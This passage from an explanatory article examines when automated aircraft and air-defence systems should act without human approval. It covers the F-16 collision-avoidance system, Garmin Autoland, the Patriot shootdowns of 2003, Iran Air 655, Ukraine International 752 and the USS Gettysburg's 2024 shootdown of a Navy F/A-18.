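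In July 2026 the FAA again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new aircraft on the agency's behalf, a power it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate at the end of production, but they don't cover whether Boeing's assumptions about pilots are realistic.

### When the pilot cannot respond

The case for letting the aircraft overrule the pilot is strongest when the pilot is unconscious or does not realise that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began using an automatic ground collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.

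In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive under full power. His instructor radioed him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up, and the student regained consciousness and flew on. A warning alone would not have helped him, because he was unconscious. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

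Pilots had worried that such a system would interrupt low flying and combat manoeuvres, so its designers made it wait until a pilot who could see the danger would already have pulled up. A pilot can also cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick. Acting without the pilot's consent suits this emergency because the pilot may be unconscious. However, the system depends on knowing where the aircraft is, so a false position could cause errors, as it does in an airliner's terrain warning system. The switch lets a pilot cancel a needless recovery, but it does not help if the system fails to react to a hill.

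Garmin, an American avionics company, applies the same idea to small aircraft. A passenger can press a button to start its Autoland system, or the system can start by itself. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and stops it on the runway. Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The aircraft landed safely at an airport near Denver.

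The system's radio messages reported that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. Autoland had started automatically because of low cabin pressure, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The pilots could have turned it off, but with ice and mountains around them and the cause of the pressure loss unknown, they decided to leave it on and monitor it. Landing was a sensible response even though the report of incapacitation was wrong. One success does not establish how reliable Autoland is, but the incident shows that pilots can have good reasons not to use an override.

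### One pilot, or none

If an aircraft can land by itself when its pilots cannot, airlines might need fewer pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other rests. EASA commissioned a study of this idea, known as extended minimum-crew operations, and of flights with a single pilot throughout. In 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that leaving one pilot alone in cruise was as safe as keeping two at the controls.

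A pilot on duty alone might fall ill or asleep, would have nobody to catch mistakes, and would sometimes need to leave the controls to use the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency would need time to wake fully and understand the situation. The captain of Air France flight 447 returned from his rest only after the aircraft had stalled. The other co-pilot had warned the one flying about the climb, which nobody could have done if he had been alone at the controls.

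EASA's conclusion does not prove that a reduced crew would be more dangerous. A second pilot is also an imperfect safeguard, since the warning on flight 447 did not prevent errors, nor did pairing students in Skitka's experiment. But an airline that wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that something else can do the same job. An automatic landing system could take over from a pilot who collapses, but it would not necessarily detect that a healthy pilot had misunderstood an instrument. EASA is now focusing on better cockpits for two-pilot crews.

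Combat drones have no pilot aboard. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters, and one of them, a General Atomics YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, hurting nobody. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot can use these figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces, so an error in them can produce the wrong movement even if every sensor reads correctly. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the fault came from a new, high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype.

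A pilot on board might not have saved the aircraft, since the two pilots of the B-2 on Guam could not save theirs. With no one on board, the fault destroyed only the aircraft. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flights. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by 1 December a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). A human can override such an aircraft only over a radio link, which an enemy may be able to jam.

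## Why did Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft?

A Patriot crew sits at the controls of its weapon and can stop a launch. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the crews' screens showed an incoming missile that did not exist.

### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers work at screens. The radar tracks an object, and the computer classifies the track by its speed, height and path, and by whether the object replies to an IFF signal. It may label the track an aircraft, a ballistic missile, which coasts along a high arc to its target, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, such as Patriot's own. The crew sees a symbol for the label and can open a display of the track's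 speed and other data. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only when the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, which is roughly step 6 on Sheridan's scale, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later helped the Army study the 2003 shootdowns.

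Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, so a computer could run the battle with little supervision. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft do fly. Early studies by Hawley and others found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left crews too little time to direct each step, so they switched to automatic, and the Army kept relying on that mode afterwards. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's decisions during an engagement.

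### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and the Patriot missile killed both men in the Tornado instantly. This account comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry.

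The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF interrogation during the flight. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the Tornado's crew had no reason to think they needed it.

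The battery lacked other ways of identifying the aircraft. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. Loading them would have helped only if Mode 1 still worked on the Tornado despite its fault. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no view of the wider air traffic.

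The radar probably measured the Tornado's path correctly, but the software mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world, and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was likely to use.

A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft as friendly. Waiting would probably have prevented the engagement too, because the computer would have reclassified the track once the Tornado changed its path. But soldiers who believe a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait, and the Army had trained them to engage early.

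Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds, and an article on the Australian Army's website The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction. The British figure deserves the most weight, because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries. A minute, unlike ten seconds, might have been enough for the crew to call the battalion.

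### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby because commanders wanted a second look before each shot. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, so an order to get ready could now start an attack.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that one Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was the missile's target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the F/A-18 was a missile.

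Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track on the radar. An officer in the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. In the last part of its flight, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile. It found the F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

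Central Command's summary, however, says the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, the officer had lost track of the mode, much as airline pilots do. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had travelled with the second battery earlier in the war, supports Hawley's version. It cites unnamed sources who described an order to bring up the launchers, followed by an automatic launch. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report, adds that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. The dispute is hard to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

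Riggs's sources say the second battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The command post and another battery seemed to confirm the track. But interference can affect several radars at once, so their agreement was weak evidence that the track was real.

The crew could have opened the track's data and checked whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. The check might have failed, because a false track could also have a false speed, but it seems to have worked for another battery about 100 miles to the south. The other F/A-18 appeared on that battery's screen as a ballistic missile. The battery also had orders to launch, but its officers waited, examined the flight data and held their fire. This account rests on unnamed sources, but it suggests that crews with the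 same equipment could catch the error if they had more time.

The Army had some warning. According to an internal report that it posted online by mistake, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that supported the US Marines. Riggs was in an operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

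An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the command post for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and based on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### The F-16

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement that Fox News reported.

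The pilot's warning correctly indicated that a radar was tracking the aircraft, but the pilot apparently could not tell whose radar it was. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Knowing where the Patriot batteries were could have corrected that belief. The people on the ground were also mistaken. Riggs, who was with them, recalls in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database that they all thought Iraqi mortars were attacking them.

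The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* says the battery was preparing to fire at the F-16, while Central Command said only that the radar had locked on. If the newspaper is right, the pilot's mistake may have saved the aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, told the paper that the pilot had done the right thing.

### Two engagements out of eleven

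American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were fratricides, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. That was bad enough to warrant an investigation, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate precisely how often Patriot makes this error in general. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. That interval also assumes the engagements were independent, but the second shootdown happened under a procedure introduced in response to the first.

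The rate also depends on whether one counts flights or the times a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, so there could have been millions of such observations. Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. Neither rate measures how often the computer misclassified an aircraft, because most of the false tracks that Riggs describes did not lead to a launch.

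There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile that Patriot engaged, so even a rare error is serious. If the computers mislabelled one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about ten false missile symbols, compared with nine real ones. A missile symbol would be wrong slightly more than half the time, even though the computers classified 99.975 per cent of friendly flights correctly. A crew that knew only that percentage would trust the symbol far too much.

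Later losses do not add to the known cases of Patriot crews shooting down friendly aircraft. Early reports blamed a Patriot for the loss of a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024, but two American officials thought this unlikely (Hodunova, 2024, *F-16 fighter jet in Ukraine unlikely shot down by 'friendly fire'*). In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, but *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected.

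### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. He had written a paper on the dangers of automated air defence in 1992 and urged the Army to be careful with the automatic mode, but had persuaded nobody.

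Hawley's explanation begins with what he calls undisciplined automation, in which engineers leave operators with whatever the machine cannot handle, as Bainbridge had warned. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for these errors, but Hawley found that it had never tested this assumption. The crews' training did not cover the errors either.

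He also attributes the shootdowns to the Army's culture. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Unlike Skitka's students, who relied on a faulty aid despite a warning, Patriot crews had been taught by the Army to rely on theirs.

Hawley also blames training by drill. The Army had crews rehearse fixed routines and judged them on how well they performed, so crews could pass without ever having to doubt a track. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The Army's normal way of assigning soldiers also put inexperienced people in key positions.

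Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A soldier who cannot judge the computer's classification will not know when to stop the weapon, so the power to stop it makes no difference. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) uses "positive human control" to mean that the decision to fire comes from conscious reasoning rather than uncritical acceptance. Hawley complains that in practice the Army could meet its requirement for such control with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

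Inadequate training explains the F/A-18 case well, because an officer who remembered what "ready" did in automatic mode could have avoided the launch. It explains the Tornado case less completely, because a better trained crew would still have had no IFF reply and no view of the wider traffic. The British inquiry also blamed the rules of engagement and flight routes planned without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Hawley admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such a system. This makes his conclusion hard to test, since any crew that fails can be called inadequately trained.

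### What the Army changed

Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the invasion, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, the battery fires only if an operator explicitly consents, so crews no longer need to keep the launchers on standby. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes this as a step back from full automation. The Army also tested a new battalion centre for firing decisions, similar in concept to the control room of a Navy Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough. Trainers added situations like those of 2003 and taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications.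 Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong.

These reforms did not give crews lasting expertise. The Army tested new software meant to fix many of the problems of 2003, but during the test Hawley saw mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, far too often. His team then showed an operational unit a different kind of training, with repeated practice under expert instructors. The results were good, and units gained access to the extra training equipment, but by 2011 the Army had done little to reorganise the training itself.

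The Army's personnel system also seldom kept soldiers in one job long enough to become competent, which Hawley estimates takes several years of full-time work. In 2017 he reported that training was still not much longer and that crews still made errors like those of 2003 in tests, especially in unscripted situations that were new to them.

### When a battery does not fire

A Patriot battery can also fail by letting a real missile through. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have protected them never fired. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to a tiny error in how the computer calculated time.

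The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends, like one third in decimals. The computer cut it off after 24 bits, which made it too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

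After Patriot's radar first detects an object, the computer predicts its next position and the radar searches a small region around that point. A missile flying at 2,000 metres per second covers nearly 700 metres in 0.34 seconds, so the radar searched the wrong place. The computer found nothing there and did not treat the first detection as a target.

The crew had no sign of the missile or of the fault, so neither semi-automatic mode nor a more careful operator would have helped. Restarting the computer would have removed the accumulated error. The Army had warned users that very long running times could cause trouble, but had not said how long was too long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

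Requiring human approval can also let a missile through. Riggs reports that Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, so a ten-second delay could bring one about ten kilometres closer. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask the Air Force for permission, and that the restrictions of April 2003 effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The restrictions did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Before then, largely automatic operation had also saved lives, probably many. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas and that none caused damage.

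Requiring human approval for each shot can let missiles through when many arrive together. Suppose eight missiles approach at once, a battery has 60 seconds to fire effectively, and an operator needs 15 seconds to judge each track. The operator can approve four shots, and the other four missiles get through. Approving all eight at once would be faster, but nobody would have checked each track. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such an attack requires a high level of automation.

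A Patriot battery could require approval to fire when the sky is full of friendly aircraft and fire automatically when many missiles are likely. This makes more sense than always firing automatically at missiles and requiring approval only for aircraft. Both aircraft in 2003 were shot down because a missile symbol was on the screen, so that rule would have removed the human check in both cases. The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation right for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for the invasion of Iraq. However, a commander has to choose the mode before the attack and may guess wrong about what the enemy will send.

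## Does a human decision to fire prevent mistaken shootdowns?

Requiring a person to approve each shot helps only if that person refuses to fire at the wrong target. In 1988, 2020 and 2024, people mistook a civilian or friendly aircraft on a screen for an attacker and decided to shoot.

### How Aegis divides the work

Two of these shootdowns involved Aegis, the combat system that connects the radar, computers and missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. In the ship's combat information centre, different sailors follow radar tracks, IFF replies, radio traffic and electronic signals, and report to the officers who decide whether to fire.

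A Patriot crew chooses between a few modes for the whole battery. An Aegis crew can instead switch on separate sets of rules, called doctrines, for different parts of the job. In their 2024 comparison of the two systems, Kahn and colleagues describe five:

- The IFF doctrine sends an IFF query to contacts within a chosen area.
- The identification doctrine labels a contact as friendly, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, course and IFF reply.
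- The drop-track doctrine removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather, from the screen.
- Auto SM picks out threatening targets and tells the crew to engage them. (SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main anti-aircraft weapon.)
- Auto-Special fires by itself at targets that meet set conditions, unless a person halts it.

A captain can keep the decision to fire while the computer sorts the contacts. But he cannot see the aircraft, so he decides from labels and reports supplied by other people and machines.

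### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The Airbus A300 was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship in the Gulf, USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors.

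Sailors on the Vincennes told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew were under great stress and expected an attack, and they had probably distorted the data to fit that expectation without realising it.

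Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis did when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. The system recorded a reply on the IFF mode that airliners use, but military aircraft use that mode too, and Bandar Abbas was both a civil and a military airfield, so the crew still had to work out what the aircraft was. One sailor also reported a reply on a purely military mode. It probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his IFF query pointing at the airfield instead of moving it with the airliner.

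The altitude was simpler because the correct figure was available in the room. But the display gave altitude as a number, so a sailor had to compare successive readings to know whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which is harder during a gun battle. The crew had only a few minutes, and they did not use the independent data they had to test their belief.

The Vincennes is the clearest case here of people doing worse than the machine they were supervising. Even so, a system firing automatically under rules set for a day of fighting might also have shot down the airliner, because the plane was flying towards the ship from an Iranian airfield and, like any airliner, could not answer a coded military query.

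### Ukraine International 752

Early on 8 January 2020, an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. A few hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defences were expecting a counterattack, but it had not closed its airspace to airliners. Iran took three days to admit that it had shot the aircraft down.

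Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report, in March 2021, that the missile unit's crew had failed to realign its radar with north after moving the unit, which left every bearing wrong by 107 degrees. The 737 was flying roughly north-west, on a course of about 310 degrees. Adding 107 degrees and subtracting a full circle gives 57 degrees, or roughly north-east. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like something coming towards Tehran from the south-west.

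The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He had orders not to fire without permission. He fired anyway, and fired again about half a minute later when the target kept going.

On this account, two countermeasures failed. The operator had no independent data to correct his radar, because it could only have come from the command centre over the broken link. He was also supposed to hold fire if he lost contact, which was a sensible limit on his authority, but nothing in the weapon enforced it. A Revolutionary Guards commander said that the operator had ten seconds to decide, which might explain the first missile but hardly explains the second.

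Critics outside Iran accepted parts of this account but doubted it was complete. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report described what had happened without explaining why. In June 2021, a Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack. But it accused Iran of offering little proof for its explanation and of blaming low-ranking soldiers, when senior officials had left the airspace open and had not managed the risk. A month earlier, in a lawsuit that Iran did not defend, an Ontario judge had ruled that the missile launches were probably intentional.

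The misaligned radar also does not fully explain the mistake. An alignment error changes the direction in which a target appears but not its displayed height or speed, so the radar should still have shown an aircraft climbing at an airliner's pace. A 107-degree error is also large enough to put all the traffic from a nearby international airport in the wrong part of the sky. A trained crew had a reasonable chance of noticing that, and Iran's report does not adequately explain why this crew did not.

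### How USS Gettysburg lost track of its own jets

Early on 22 December 2024, Red Sea time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. The Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service and far better sensors than the Vincennes, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

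The Navy published a heavily redacted, 152-page investigation in December 2025. In the accompanying summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group of ships, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

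The Gettysburg commanded air defence for the group but had barely worked with the other ships. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them and had rejoined them in the Red Sea three days earlier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a ten-day joint exercise before the deployment was cut to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. The cruiser also took no part in planning that night's air strikes on the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. Sailors in its combat information centre did not know when the jets would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

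The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and that night they struck back sooner than the crew expected. *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official who said the carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Commanders sent some of the strike jets to hunt for more missiles and drones. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to object, Air Force Times reports. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed.

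The ship's two main automatic ways of recognising friendly aircraft were both unreliable. Its IFF had failed on and off throughout the deployment, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes not showing encrypted ones. Link 16, the data network over which aircraft broadcast their position and identity, had worked poorly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The crew had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command.

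A new watch then took over in the combat information centre, and the sailors coming on duty did not know that the IFF had failed, according to The Washington Times (2025). Around the same time, a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shooting. The radar on the E-2D surveillance aircraft overhead was also faulty. The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's radar screens as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

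The missed handover mattered because the meaning of IFF silence depends on how well the IFF works. Suppose ten contacts approach a ship, eight friendly and two hostile. If the IFF recognises 98 per cent of friends, it will miss an average of 0.16 of the eight, so a silent contact is hostile about 93 per cent of the time (2 out of 2.16). If it recognises only half of them, four friends will be silent along with the two enemies, and a silent contact is hostile only a third of the time. The sailors on the new watch saw the same screen in either case, so they needed to know about the fault to read it correctly.

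### The evidence in the room

People on the cruiser and the carrier had evidence that the contacts were friendly. The investigation found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

The most detailed description of that evidence is unofficial. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its findings, and relied on unnamed informants. By his account, one operator received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the jet before the crew reduced radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labelled it a hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet by the signals from its own radar,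 but reported this by pressing a button instead of saying it aloud, and the report got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier said over the air defence radio that the aircraft was friendly, but did not insist.

Eyer also describes a common-cause failure. He says that encrypted IFF replies, Link 16 identity messages and reports from the electronic warfare operators all passed through one Aegis program, which had faults that could delay all three, and that the crew had not been told about these faults. If he is right, three seemingly independent ways of recognising a friend depended on the same faulty program. The official findings, as published, confirm problems with the first two but include less about the third.

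Aegis also has an automatic safeguard. Eyer writes that it queries a target before launch and will not fire at one that gives a valid encrypted reply. With the reply stuck or missing, this safeguard would not have worked, leaving the captain as the last protection against a false label. Another system, which pools radar measurements from several ships and aircraft, could have identified the jet independently, but Eyer writes that it was down that night.

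### Two missiles and five minutes

The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the crew of a second jet saw another missile coming. The pilot accelerated with the afterburners and told his colleague he had a hand on the ejection handle, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

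Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." At about the same time, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that the display had earlier shown as a missile. Word of a possible mistake spread, but Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and the aircrews received conflicting information from the carrier and the cruiser.

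The Navy uses "command by negation" in such a fight, which means the air defence commander acts on his own judgement unless the admiral or the admiral's watch officer forbids it. This resembles step 6 on Sheridan's scale, with a subordinate in place of the computer, so a superior who is slow to understand the situation in effect consents. The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. He had only about a minute, but that was far longer than the Qantas pilots had, and a single spoken order would have been enough.

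### Blame and repairs

The investigators mostly blamed the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that he had lost track of the situation, partly because of earlier decisions outside his control, and that his team could not help him understand it again. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risk that had built up across the group.

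A new captain took over in January 2025. The Washington Times says that the old one left after a normal two-year tour, and the Navy has not said what discipline anyone received. Eyer feared that the Navy would blame one captain and leave the wider faults uncorrected. Investigators found that details of the shootdown reached social media before the report came out because the aircrews were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat.

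The repairs suggest that much of the problem extended beyond one ship. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF fault affected the fleet "across the board", not only cruisers. After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis and began 15 training initiatives. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is therefore hard to accept, and it also conflicts with its own description of the broken IFF. The statement would be fair if it meant only that no fault launched a missile by itself.

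Repairing the software should restore some of the independent data, but it does not ensure that the crew starting a new watch learns what is broken, or that a sailor who disagrees with the captain keeps saying so. Both problems are harder to fix and test than the software. The published accounts give the number of training initiatives but not their results.

### Does the Navy lean towards the human?

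Kahn and colleagues published their comparison of Patriot and Aegis in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired. They attribute the difference between the Army and the Navy to staffing, instructions and training, because the two systems can do much the same things automatically. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned that the IFF may be malfunctioning and recommended sending aircraft to look at any contact that does not reply.

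The comparison explains the Vincennes well, since its crew was trained to trust its own judgement over the machine's and misread correct data. The Gettysburg fits less well. Some of its crew apparently had the right answer, as one would hope from a service that puts many people on the task. But the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, and Air Force Times reports a false belief that the IFF and Link 16 were working. This looks like automation bias in a service that was supposed to favour human judgement. The crew also relied on the absence of a message, much as Skitka's students did.

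This problem was already present in the 1991 manual, which tells sailors to doubt the IFF but also says they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. The rule makes sense for a ship under attack, because waiting too long could get hundreds of people killed. But it also means that a broken IFF counts as evidence that a friendly aircraft is an enemy, when nobody has time to check. Current Navy rules may differ, since the manual is more than 30 years old.

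The comparison also rests on very few disasters, and the services differ in more ways than their attitude to automation. A cruiser has a roomful of specialists, while a Patriot control station has two soldiers. But the Gettysburg case suggests that extra people are of limited use if their doubts do not reach the person who decides.

Kahn and colleagues argue more broadly that an organisation's training and rules shape how its people use automation. The Gettysburg case supports this, since the weak joint training and the missed handover were organisational failures. But the case undermines the idea that a whole service has one settled bias about automation, because a crew can distrust a machine in principle and still fail to notice on a particular night that it has stopped working.

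### When the shooter is a pilot

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which could mean ground-based missiles or fighter aircraft. The next day, people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory. A US official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had mistakenly launched three missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*.

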